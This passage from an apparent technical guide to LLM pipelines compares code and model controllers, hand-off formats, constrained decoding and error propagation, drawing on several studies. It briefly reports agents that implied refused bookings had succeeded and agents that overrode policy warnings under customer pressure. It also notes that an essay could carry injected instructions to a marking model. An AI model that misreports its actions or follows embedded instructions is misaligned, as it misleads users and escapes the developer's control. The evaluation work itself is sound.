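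Refusals can also mislead the user. In one set of tests with the smaller model, the gate refused 86 bookings, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply still implied that the booking had been made, because the refusal reached the agent only with the next message. Returning the refusal immediately, so that the agent could rewrite its reply, solved this without lowering the success rate.

Directives and enforcement used no more tokens than the raw transcript, even counting the matcher's calls, because the agent's replies were shorter and every later call included them as input. The checklist used 34% to 58% more tokens because each copy stayed in the conversation.

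### Rules about bookings and judgements about timing

Zhang and colleagues also tried enforcement on two benchmarks built by other researchers. In the airline part of τ²-bench, one model acts as a customer service agent while another plays the customer. The agent can change bookings in a database and has a written policy saying which changes the airline allows. The booking system does not check the cancellation rules itself. The researchers had the model turn the policy into 16 rules, and a program then checked each attempted change against them.

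With Qwen3-235B, the share of successful runs rose from 0.39 to 0.54, though the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 4 to 26 points. The share of runs with changes the task did not call for fell from 54% to 35%. The success rate was 0.52 when the agent was shown the relevant facts and rules, and 0.49 when it received a warning it could override by repeating the call, so this test does not clearly separate the three methods. The agent overrode the warning eight times, typically when the simulated customer pressed for an exception.

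Enforcement made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, whose score went from 0.730 to 0.755. It was already much better at the task, and only 3.5% of its runs contained anything that the rules could catch, compared with 24% for the larger model. Its mistakes were mostly errors such as choosing the wrong flight in a change that the policy allowed.

In PM-Bench, an agent goes through a simulated week of 80 short scenes, with 81 tasks that come due at a certain time or when something happens in a scene. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. The difficulty is recognising from a piece of text that a task is now due, and a list of finished and cancelled tasks does little to help with that.

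Showing the model the record worked best. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the raw transcript and 0.77 with the record, while directives and two kinds of enforcement scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The smaller model scored 0.63 with the raw transcript, but only 0.55 when the program refused any task that the matcher had not judged to be due. The matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due, so in each run the program refused about 22 of the agent's choices, about 17 of which were correct. When the program refused only finished or cancelled tasks, the score was 0.66.

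It seems sensible to enforce in code the decisions that follow from recorded facts, and to be much more careful about enforcing a model's reading of a text. In the essay pipeline, code can safely enforce the limit of two returns. But MATCH has to judge whether a student's paragraph meets a criterion, and if it gets this wrong, strict code will carry the mistake forward.

### Changing only the controller

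*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares code and a model as controllers for translating COBOL programs into Python. Many banks and governments still depend on COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Models translated 382 COBOL programs, averaging about 1,200 lines, from a standard test suite. The suite contains tests for each program, so Lwin and Kumar could compare each translation's output with the original's.

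Both versions used the same models, prompts and tools. In one, code fixed the order of steps: apply the translated code, validate it, test it, and retry a limited number of times. In the other, the model decided which tool to use next, how to repair a failure and when to stop. Each program was run repeatedly. The table shows the average share of test cases that a translation got right, the same average for the worst tenth of the runs, and the share of runs in which the translation passed every test.

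| Model | Controller | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst tenth of runs | Runs passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 94.3% | 87.2% |
| | Model | 95.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |

Lwin and Kumar conclude that code control is more stable and cheaper without reducing translation quality, but their quality results are mixed. Code control was ahead by at most half a point on accuracy and by less than one point on the worst runs. Model control was ahead by 1.6 to 3.4 points on runs passing every test, the largest quality difference in the table. This difference may also matter most in practice, because someone still has to fix a program that fails a single test.

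None of these differences is large, and the table has no margins of error. The reported totals for individual tests are 154 failures under code and 174 under the model, but the rows for each part of the suite add up to 201 and 208. Code has slightly fewer failures by either count.

The difference in token use is much clearer. On the most demanding groups of programs, a successful translation often took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens when the model chose the next step and roughly 400,000 to 700,000 when code did. Lwin and Kumar put the largest reduction at 3.5 times. Their dollar figures are harder to believe, because a cost of over $140 for at most 2.25 million tokens would mean more than $60 per million, several times the list price of any of these models.

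The extra tokens may also explain the model's higher success rate. A model that decides when to stop can keep repairing a program longer than a fixed pipeline with a retry limit. Lwin and Kumar did not test a fixed pipeline with a higher limit, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the model did better because it chose its steps well or just because it made more attempts.

### Does model control have to fail over long runs?

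*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for code. It argues that looping, branching and stopping are deterministic work, and that giving this work to a probabilistic model is a category error. A model samples each decision about what to do next, so each has some chance of being wrong, and a long enough run will include an error. A better model delays the first error but cannot rule it out. In the paper's example, a job fetches eight web pages and summarises each one. A model in charge might fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth, or stop early, while a three-line loop visits all eight every time.

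This is correct as a claim about guarantees, since only code can guarantee that a loop runs eight times. Panda and colleagues also measured a decline in the direction that Qi and colleagues predict. Randomness cannot fully explain that decline, though, because the models ran at temperature zero and still lost their place.

A process without a guarantee can still be reliable enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro made no scored mistakes in 32 projects of 44 messages each, once the brief was clear. The essay pipeline makes at most twelve model calls, so a good model's error rate over twelve steps matters more than its error rate over ten thousand.

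The argument also assumes that mistakes go uncorrected. In the COBOL study, Lwin and Kumar found that model control produced fully working programs more often, and the model's repeated choices did not lower the success rate as the argument implies. This is probably because the model could see test results. If it took a wasteful or mistaken step, the tests still failed, and it could try something else. Such mistakes use extra tokens, and token use in the study was high. Where there are no tests, as in marking essays, a skipped step could easily go unnoticed.

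Models still make decisions when code controls the sequence of steps. Qi and colleagues let a program ask a model which stage should come next and then branch on the answer. The program limits the options and the number of rounds, but the answer is still a model's guess, and wrong guesses can matter a lot. In the purchasing experiment, a matcher that misread about one request in forty lowered the enforced version's success rate by 22 points.

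Qi and colleagues support their argument with an agent that operates a computer through its screen. On three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, it succeeded 86.8% of the time with at most 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the best system reached 80.4% with up to 100 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model inside their agent, scored 72.1%. But they did not test their agent with the model choosing the steps, so other parts of their software could account for its higher score.

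Fixed code can only do what someone anticipated. Qi and colleagues partly avoid this by letting functions call other functions while the program runs, so the path doesn't have to be set in advance. For open-ended jobs such as looking for security flaws, their program sets a maximum number of steps and the model chooses each one. They accept that brainstorming, or research with no known stages, may go better when the model chooses the steps. Lwin and Kumar expect the same of exploratory program changes and work with incomplete requirements, though neither team tested such tasks.

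If a student answered an essay question with a labelled diagram, the essay pipeline would treat it like a blank essay and send it to a person. An agent might recognise the diagram as an answer and mark it sensibly, or it might award marks without opening the mark scheme. An exam board would probably rather pay the human marker. Mistakes matter less to a programmer exploring unfamiliar code, who would probably prefer the agent.

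## What one stage passes to the next

Each stage has only its own instructions and the hand-off to work from, whether code or a model picked that stage. The developer has to decide how much information to send, in what form, and whether to include the evidence behind that information.

### A point lost between EXTRACT and MATCH

Suppose a history essay on the causes of the First World War contains this sentence: "The railways moved armies fast, but the timetables could not be changed once they started, so the politicians had no time left to talk." The mark scheme gives one mark for naming railways as a factor and another for explaining how they made war harder to avoid. EXTRACT is instructed to list the student's points briefly, so it outputs "Railways moved armies fast."

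MATCH receives the list and the mark scheme. It correctly finds support in the list for the first mark and none for the second. SCORE awards one mark out of two, and CHECK confirms the score if it works from the same list. The student loses a mark because of the list EXTRACT produced, although every later stage worked correctly.

The word "brief" caused the fault, because it made EXTRACT drop details without knowing which ones earned marks. A better model in MATCH would make no difference, and a gate would pass the list, because it is well formed and everything in it is true. Giving EXTRACT the mark scheme would help, though it might then list points from the scheme that the student never made.

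### The whole history or a summary

The simplest protection is to pass everything to the next stage. A one-page essay is under a thousand tokens, so the pipeline could easily give MATCH the essay along with the list.

In longer pipelines, cost and the weaker performance of models on long inputs argue for sending less, as MarkovSim does.

But a shortened history can leave out something that matters. In the purchasing experiment, the matcher misread some requests without the earlier conversation, and the agent repeated much more of the work it had already finished when its own receipt was removed. Neither result directly compares a summary with a full history, but both suggest that it is hard to predict which line a later call will need.

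A common compromise is to send the summary and the original together, as the grader AutoSCORE does. Errors in the summary still seem to have hurt AutoSCORE on biology answers. A model that receives both may work mostly from the tidier summary.

### Free text or fields

EXTRACT could describe the essay in ordinary prose or fill in named fields. Prose can include anything, such as a remark that the student seems to confuse two alliances. Code can check fields more easily, but a record whose only field is "point" has no field for that remark, so the developer has to foresee the need for one.

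The most useful field to add is probably a source field containing the student's exact words for each point. Code can then search the essay for each quotation and reject any point whose quotation is not there, without another model call. This catches invented points, which become harder to detect as later stages reword them, but it does not catch omitted points. But if EXTRACT had copied the whole sentence about railways next to its brief version, MATCH would have had the information it needed for the second mark.

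A confidence field is less clearly useful. If EXTRACT writes "confidence: 0.8", the model generated that number along with the rest of its output, and it means little until someone has checked against marked essays that about 80% of points with that score are right. A sentence stating the specific doubt, such as "does not say which country's timetables", is more useful to MATCH.

### How constrained decoding works

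If code is to read the fields, they have to arrive in the right form. *Constrained decoding* forces a model's output to fit a format by blocking every token that would break it. The format might be a list of permitted words or a *schema*, a description of the fields that a JSON record must have and the type of value that each can hold. For each token:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, as usual.
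2. A checking program, often a small finite state machine, works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. Programmers call this *masking*.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token from those that remain, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

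An allowed token with probability *p* therefore ends up with probability *p*/*Z*. Suppose CHECK may output only ACCEPT, RETURN or PERSON, and each word is one token. Without the mask, the model would most likely begin with "I", as in "I cannot accept this mark", and would give the three permitted words probabilities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. Their sum, *Z*, is 0.40, so after masking the probabilities become 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. At temperature zero, CHECK outputs RETURN.

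The checking takes little time on current software. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown of between 5% and 27%.

### Valid form, wrong content

Even the form is only as reliable as the checking program. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these programs on nearly 10,000 schemas, mostly from real software. Some programs were too strict and blocked valid output, and others were too loose and let invalid output through. On one set of schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the open-source program Guidance produced valid output for 41% of the schemas. OpenAI's program accepted only 9% of them, but its output was valid for all of those. The software has changed since, and a list of a student's points needs a much simpler schema. A reply can also reach its length limit before the record is complete, which is another reason to keep the ERROR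 state.

Constrained decoding does not check whether the content is correct. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had it write a record of each with the date, time, length, attendee and topic. Every record was valid in both conditions, but 91.5% were correct when the prompt merely asked for JSON and only 48.0% when the decoder enforced the same schema. Nearly all of the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the record gave 180, which a calendar program would accept.

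Ray also ran three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers without enforcement were in a form that a program could not use, so the share that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. However, the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. This makes enforcement do more harm than good in a pipeline, because a gate can catch malformed records but can't tell when a valid one is wrong.

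### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about what causes such losses. Verma's measurements point to enforcement as the cause. Three open models, with their reasoning mode off, attempted 200 grade-school maths problems in three ways. The table shows the percentage each model got right each way, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
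|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Asking for JSON raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.7 points on the first two models and lowered it by 3.4 on the third. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points respectively, though the 4.4-point drop is noisy.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Format Tax*. They tested six open models on competition maths, graduate science and logic puzzles, in four formats. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, the request alone was enough to produce one.

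Both teams tested Qwen3-8B and got similar results for enforcement on that model, 1.2 points for Verma and about 2 for Lee and colleagues. Their results for the request differ, as it helped on Verma's easy problems but hurt on the harder tasks.

The 25-point loss for Llama is harder to explain. Geng and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school maths from the same benchmark and found that enforcement slightly improved accuracy, from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8% depending on the program. Their schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, and they took care over the prompt. Since the model and the type of problem were the same, the difference probably comes from the schema, the prompt or the software. Verma advises measuring the loss on the exact setup before using it, which seems right.

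Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement cannot hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and is about to write the answer, and the format permits the correct answer, *Y\**. Let *Z₁*, *Z₂* and so on be the sums from step 4 at each token of *Y\**. Then the probability of writing *Y\** with enforcement is

P(*Y\**) / (*Z₁* × *Z₂* × … × *Zₜ*),

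where P(*Y\**) is its probability without enforcement. No *Z* is greater than 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. The CHECK example works the same way: if RETURN is correct, masking raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.625. At temperature zero, the argument is simpler still. If every token of the correct answer was already the model's first choice and the format allows them all, blocking other tokens changes nothing.

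The proof requires the reasoning to come first and to be the same in both cases. It does not cover a model that would identify the faulty mark only while writing a sentence about it. Before that sentence, ACCEPT might be more likely than RETURN, and masking forces the choice before the model has written anything. Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt.

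The experiments on eleven open models fit the proof, partly because the scoring was strict. Gemma 2 9B got 0% of grade-school maths problems right when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when the decoder enforced it, because almost none of its unenforced replies counted as valid JSON. The scoring rejected even a correct record if the model had wrapped it in Markdown code-block marks. A few lines of code to strip those marks would probably have recovered many of these answers.

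Restricting the answer's content also improved the score on a task that required joining the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B first reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as JSON. Enforcing only the JSON left its score at 53.6%, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. Some of the errors were copying mistakes. In one case, a model had worked out "a, a, d, y" but then wrote "aaday".

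The essay pipeline could use a similar rule. The transition table sends MATCH to ERROR if MATCH cites a criterion that is not in the mark scheme. Constrained decoding could prevent this by allowing only real criterion numbers. But if a student's point fits no criterion, the model would then have to assign it to one anyway, and code could not catch that error as it can catch a nonexistent criterion number. The developer can avoid this by adding "none" to the permitted values.

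### Reasoning first, format second

Although these researchers disagree, they make much the same recommendation, to let the model reason freely and put the answer into the format afterwards.

A pipeline can get formatted output without restricting the model's reasoning by using two calls, one to answer and one to reformat. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do both in one call. The model writes without restrictions until it produces a trigger, and from then on the decoder enforces the format. An opening brace is a poor trigger because one in the middle of the reasoning can cut it short. The marker that the model uses to end its reply works better because the model has finished by then. On grade-school maths, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% with its reasoning inside enforced JSON, 74.7% when a larger model reformatted its unrestricted answer, and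 77.9% with the trigger.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested how requesting JSON in the prompt, without enforcing the format, affects accuracy. The prompt asked for a long record containing the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. On hard competition maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the record, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. A prompt of similar length asking for the same content in prose lowered Haiku's score by only 8 points. When the models reasoned first and wrote the JSON afterwards, Haiku recovered about 80% of the loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87%.

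Haiku's accuracy fell largely because the long records hit the token limit before reaching an answer. The same thing happened in Verma's first run, where Qwen3-8B scored an implausible 27% because its reasoning mode was on. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points after Fan quadrupled the limit. Its accuracy fell even more, to 10%, when it was forced to reply with a tool call, because it wrote only the values for the tool and no working.

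Stronger models lose less accuracy. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in three newer commercial models when the prompt asked for a format. One of them was Haiku 4.5, which lost a lot in Fan's test, where the record was much heavier. Opus 4.7, the strongest model in Fan's tests, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133. A developer who uses a current leading model for EXTRACT will probably lose little accuracy by asking for a simple list in JSON. A small, cheap model in the same role needs to write freely before it fills in the fields.

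### The broken telephone

Besides any problems with format, every stage that rewrites a text can change what it says. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* by having a model translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, each time starting from the previous result. The texts were passages of 100 to 200 words, 150 each from collections of news articles, book summaries and film scripts. The researchers broke each version into single facts and had another model check them against the original.

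In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After ten rounds, the story was about a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. After a hundred, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock.

Thai distorted the texts most, and French was among the languages that distorted them least. On the news articles, Llama lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. The other model, Mistral 7B, did worse than Llama in every language and was also worst in Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the languages differ because of their similarity to English and the amount of each in the training data.

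Longer chains distorted the text more. When each round went through both French and Thai, with the work split at random between the two models, only about 6% of the facts still matched the original after ten rounds. Mixing the models did not reliably help. Through French, the mixture did worse than either model alone, and through Thai it did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. Texts also drifted when the models only rephrased them in English, so translation is not the only cause.

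The researchers then tried two remedies on 30 news articles, using Llama. At a temperature close to zero, with French as the other language, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A prompt with detailed instructions to preserve the meaning and lose nothing kept more of the facts than a one-line request to translate.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and a marking pipeline has three or four hand-offs rather than a hundred rounds. The steady result at low temperature also may not carry over. A model that repeatedly translates its own translation can settle on a wording that no longer changes, though it doesn't recover what the first two rounds lost. EXTRACT, MATCH and SCORE each do something different to the text, so their output may not settle in the same way.

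In another telephone experiment, by Liu and colleagues (2025), 15 copies of a model passed a message along in their own words and kept it fairly intact. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use models to simulate groups of people, notes that the original prompt told each copy to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". In a rerun without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster, and the difference between this group and one told to be as inaccurate as possible was not statistically significant. Much of the fidelity in the first experiment therefore came from the instruction. The experiment measured drift with a general score for similarity of meaning, which could easily miss a changed number, so it is better evidence about overall drift than about individual facts.

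Although that instruction would spoil an experiment on human rumours, it is an easy way to improve a pipeline. EXTRACT's original instructions did the reverse by asking for brevity, which makes the model more likely to leave things out.

### What EXTRACT should send to MATCH

A better hand-off for the sentence about railways would look like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Railway timetables left politicians no time to negotiate | MATCH compares it with the criteria |
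| Quotation | The student's whole sentence, copied exactly | Code can confirm that it is in the essay, and MATCH can see what the summary dropped |
| Place | Paragraph 3 | A person can find the passage if the student appeals |
| Doubt | Does not say which country's timetables | MATCH can allow for it |

The instructions should ask for every point, including weak ones, and should not ask for brevity. A small model should write free-form notes before it fills in the fields. MATCH should get both the record and the essay, with the essay in a separate, labelled part of the prompt, because a student could write instructions to the marker in the essay and a model might follow them.

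The evidence for this design is indirect. The telephone experiments support copying text rather than rewording it, and the work on formats supports letting the model reason before it fills in the fields and giving it a way to answer "none". The main reason to use quotations is that code can check them.

A 300-page report is too long to send to every stage in full, so the quotation and its page number matter more. A later stage that can open the file can use them to find and read the page.

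## How an error in one stage reaches the final output

When EXTRACT shortens the student's sentence about railways, the student loses a mark even though MATCH, SCORE and CHECK all work correctly. This is *error propagation*, in which a mistake made in one stage carries into the output of later stages. The damage depends on how often stages make mistakes, how many of those mistakes reach the final output, and whether anything in the pipeline can detect them.

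### Multiplying the stages

The usual rough estimate of a pipeline's accuracy multiplies the accuracies of its stages. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, apply it to a ten-stage pipeline that writes systematic reviews, which pool the results of all the studies on a medical question. If each stage is right 95% of the time, the pipeline is right 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. By the same estimate, the four-stage essay pipeline would be right about 81% of the time.

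The estimate assumes that errors are independent, that nothing later repairs them, and that any error ruins the result. All three assumptions usually make the estimate too pessimistic.

When ten stages are each 95% accurate and an error in any of them spoils the output, the pipeline's accuracy depends on how much their errors overlap. If every stage fails on the same 5% of essays, perhaps because those essays are confused, the pipeline is also 95% accurate, however many stages it has. If no two stages fail on the same essay, it is 50% accurate. If the stages fail independently, it is about 60% accurate, but errors tend to cluster in hard cases, so the true figure is probably higher.

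Later steps can also repair errors. In Lin and Yeh's pipeline, people make decisions at five points, such as which studies to include when the model's two screening passes disagree, and they can correct earlier mistakes there. Many errors do little harm. If the pipeline wrongly excludes one small trial, the pooled result may hardly change, and if EXTRACT misses a point that earns no marks, the essay's mark stays the same.

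Lin and Yeh conclude that the 60% figure substantially overstates the problem, partly because their pipeline uses ordinary code to compute statistics. That seems right, but they have not yet tested how accurate the pipeline is.

The estimate can also be too optimistic. A developer who tests MATCH on tidy, handwritten lists of points may measure 95% and then find that it does worse on the lists EXTRACT writes.

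### When one error makes the next more likely

A stage that works from a faulty hand-off may make new mistakes of its own. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give a simple formula for this. Let *qₜ* be the chance that step *t* fails, and let *q* be the chance that a step fails when everything before it was right. Then

*qₜ* ≈ *q* + *c* × (*q₁* + *q₂* + … + *qₜ₋₁*),

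where *c* measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for the next leaves *qₜ₊₁* ≈ (1 + *c*) × *qₜ*. The chance of failure therefore grows by the same factor at every step:

*qₜ* ≈ *q* × (1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹.

For example, if *q* is 5% and *c* is 0.1, the tenth step fails about 11.8% of the time. A ten-step run then contains 0.8 errors on average, compared with 0.5 if errors did not affect later steps. The chance of a run with no errors is still 60%, because each step has a 5% risk of failure until the first error occurs. In this model, carried-over errors add more errors to runs that already have one, but they do not increase the share of runs that contain an error.

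The values in this example are invented. Liu, Wang and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative approximation and did not fit it to data. It assumes that an old error keeps its full influence forever. It cannot hold for long chains, since the numbers above give the 33rd step a failure probability above 100%.

### Planting errors in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a pipeline and followed them through it. The pipeline answers questions about companies' financial filings in four stages. A Researcher extracts figures from the filing, an Analyst uses them to compute ratios and yearly changes, a Writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks that the report is internally consistent. Each later stage sees only the previous stage's output, so only the Researcher sees the filing.

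In one illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves the report.

They ran the pipeline on 140 questions and changed two or three figures in each of the Researcher's outputs, 346 in all. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. After every stage, they looked for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, looked for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures. A program compared the numbers in the text with reference values, which included the Researcher's output from before the change. The table shows the share of the 346 errors that each method found.

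| Output of | Judge | Program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

According to Singh and Pawar, each stage makes the error harder to detect. A wrong number is easy to check, a ratio computed from it is harder, and a sentence explaining the ratio is harder still.

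This is plausible, but the percentages are shares of all 346 errors, so an error that the Writer left out of the report also counts as undetected. That probably happened often. When Singh and Pawar later ran the pipeline on another model without any checks, they found 96.8% of the planted numbers in the text after the first stage and only 60.7% at the end. This is slightly steeper than the fall in the judge's detection rate, so the errors that stayed in the report may have been no harder to spot than before. But an error can remain in the report after its number is removed. For example, a report that omits the $71.2 billion but mentions the 8.3% increase is still wrong.

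### Timing or the power to correct

The main experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks. Another ran a number-matching program once, on the final report. The third ran the same program at each of the three hand-offs, where it marked wrong figures with a correction before passing the text on.

| | No checks | End check | Gates at every hand-off |
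|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when you verify matters more than whether you verify. Their experiment cannot support this, because the end check could detect a wrong figure but no later stage could fix it. The version with the end check therefore wrote its reports exactly as the unchecked version did, and the differences between the two, 2.3 points and 0.28 in quality ratings, are presumably random variation. The quality ratings of the unchecked version and the version with gates differ by only 0.23, so it is hard to tell whether the gates lowered quality at all. A fair test of timing would let the end check send its findings back to the Writer, and Singh and Pawar did not run one.

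They also argue that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the last hand-off, because the third gate flagged only 10.7% of them. But only 24.6% of the planted numbers were still in the Writer's text after the earlier gates, so the third gate flagged roughly two in five of the errors that were left. In the first experiment, which had no gates, the program found 67.1% of the errors in the finished report.

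The survival formula has the same weakness as the simple product, because it assumes that the gates miss errors independently. The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, so the formula predicts that 10.6% would get past all three, but 23.1% did. (Some of those errors then dropped out of the text, so only 16.2% survived to the end.) The misses overlapped heavily. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later gates found only about 6% of what the first had missed. If the gates had been independent, the second alone would have found about half. If the program fails to match a number at one gate because of rounding or a change of units, it will probably fail again at the next.

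Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first gate, but the second also seems to matter. After the first gate had flagged three quarters of the errors, 70.2% of the planted numbers still appeared in the Analyst's output. The large fall, to 24.6%, came after the second gate. Perhaps the later models needed to see the correction twice. Nobody tested the first gate alone, so its contribution is unclear.

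Even when a gate catches an error, the correct figure may not reach the report. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate flagged a wrong figure, later stages removed it without adding the correct one, leaving a gap in the analysis. If code replaced the number directly, the pipeline would not have to rely on a model to follow the correction.

The biggest limitation is that the gates had the correct values. A pipeline that reads new filings would not have them, because finding them is the Researcher's job. Its gates could search the filing for each figure, which would catch invented numbers but not a real number from the wrong year or row. The planted errors were also large. Singh and Pawar did not test changes of less than 5%, and they expect gates to catch fewer of those.

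Their results still show that a program with trustworthy reference values and the ability to pass on corrections can remove most planted errors from the final report. The three gates made no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds in total.

### Trying again after a rejection

A gate can also send work back for another attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that retrying does not make the accepted results more accurate if every attempt starts from the same input and faces the same check.

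Suppose that each attempt by MATCH has a 72% chance of producing a correct result that passes the gate, an 8% chance of producing a wrong result that passes, and a 20% chance of producing a result that the gate rejects. With up to three attempts, MATCH almost always sends on a result, which is correct 89.3% of the time and wrong 9.9% of the time. Retries let through more correct results and slightly more wrong ones, and 10% of the accepted results are wrong with or without them.

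To lower that 10%, the developer needs a better check or a better stage. A longer pipeline needs a lower error rate at each gate. To guarantee 95% reliability over ten stages in the worst case, fewer than about 0.5% of the results each gate accepts can be wrong. A pipeline that can repair errors later could tolerate a higher rate. The proof also does not cover retries whose prompts explain what was wrong with the previous attempt, which is one more reason to include that explanation.

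### Why consistency checks miss these errors

The Reviewer in the financial pipeline could check only whether the report was internally consistent. With no gates in place, 65.9% of the planted numbers appeared in the Writer's report, and 60.7% remained after the Reviewer had finished. This is unsurprising, because the Analyst had correctly calculated the 8.3% increase from the $71.2 billion, so comparing the two figures would reveal no error.

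*SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between the parts of an output is weak evidence that they are correct. It uses 100 data-analysis tasks built from published scientific articles. In each task, an AI agent receives a question and the data, and must write code, numerical results, a chart and a list of claims. The evaluation runs the code and compares each part with the original analysis, allowing approved alternative methods. It also checks whether the parts agree with each other. A single agent does all the work, but each part depends on the one before, as in a pipeline.

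Across ten full runs with different models and settings, 718 attempts produced code that ran. In 59.6% of these, the agent had selected or transformed the data wrongly, and in 49.3% the numerical results were wrong. The agent's claims contradicted its own results in only 8.6%.

Agreement between the claims and the agent's results was almost unrelated to whether the results were right. Claims matched results in 91.8% of attempts with correct results and 91.0% of attempts with wrong ones. A consistency check used to detect errors would therefore flag 9.0% of wrong results and 8.2% of right ones. A flag would raise the probability that a result is wrong only from 49% to about 52%.

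Comparing the results with the chart was more useful. The two disagreed in 17.8% of attempts with wrong results and 2.7% of attempts with correct ones, so about 86% of disagreements would indicate a wrong result. But this check would miss more than four in five wrong results.

A final sentence can also be correct when part of the calculation behind it is wrong, so a reviewer who reads only that sentence would miss the error. In one task, an agent estimates how much extreme heat increases the workload of food delivery. The analysis produces an estimate and two confidence limits on a logarithmic scale, and the agent has to convert all three. If it converts only the estimate, it can still report the correct increase of 18.0%, but its data file and chart will show the confidence interval on the wrong scale.

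A reviewer without the source can still judge whether a figure is plausible, but this catches some kinds of error more often than others. Singh and Pawar asked several models to look for the planted errors in the Researcher's output before later stages changed it. Depending on the model, they found 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages, because the changes often produced odd values. They found only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, because a cost that is 13% too high is still plausible for a large company. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of all the errors. Stronger models will do better, but they still can't tell which of two believable figures is in a filing they can't see.

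### Which stage the errors come from

These studies make early errors look like the main problem. In SCIRIGOR, 48.2% of failed attempts first went wrong in selecting or transforming the data, and 30.1% failed because the code did not run or required files were missing. Only 9.8% first failed after the numerical results were done. Counting only the first failure overstates the share of early errors, because it leaves out later mistakes in the same attempt.

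*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in a pipeline that processes peer reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers. The pipeline splits each review into single opinions, classifies them by subject, and groups those that make the same point. Where reviewers disagree with each other or with the paper's authors, a model uses the meta-review, a summary by the person handling the paper, to decide which side was right. Doctoral students checked the pipeline's work on 50 papers.

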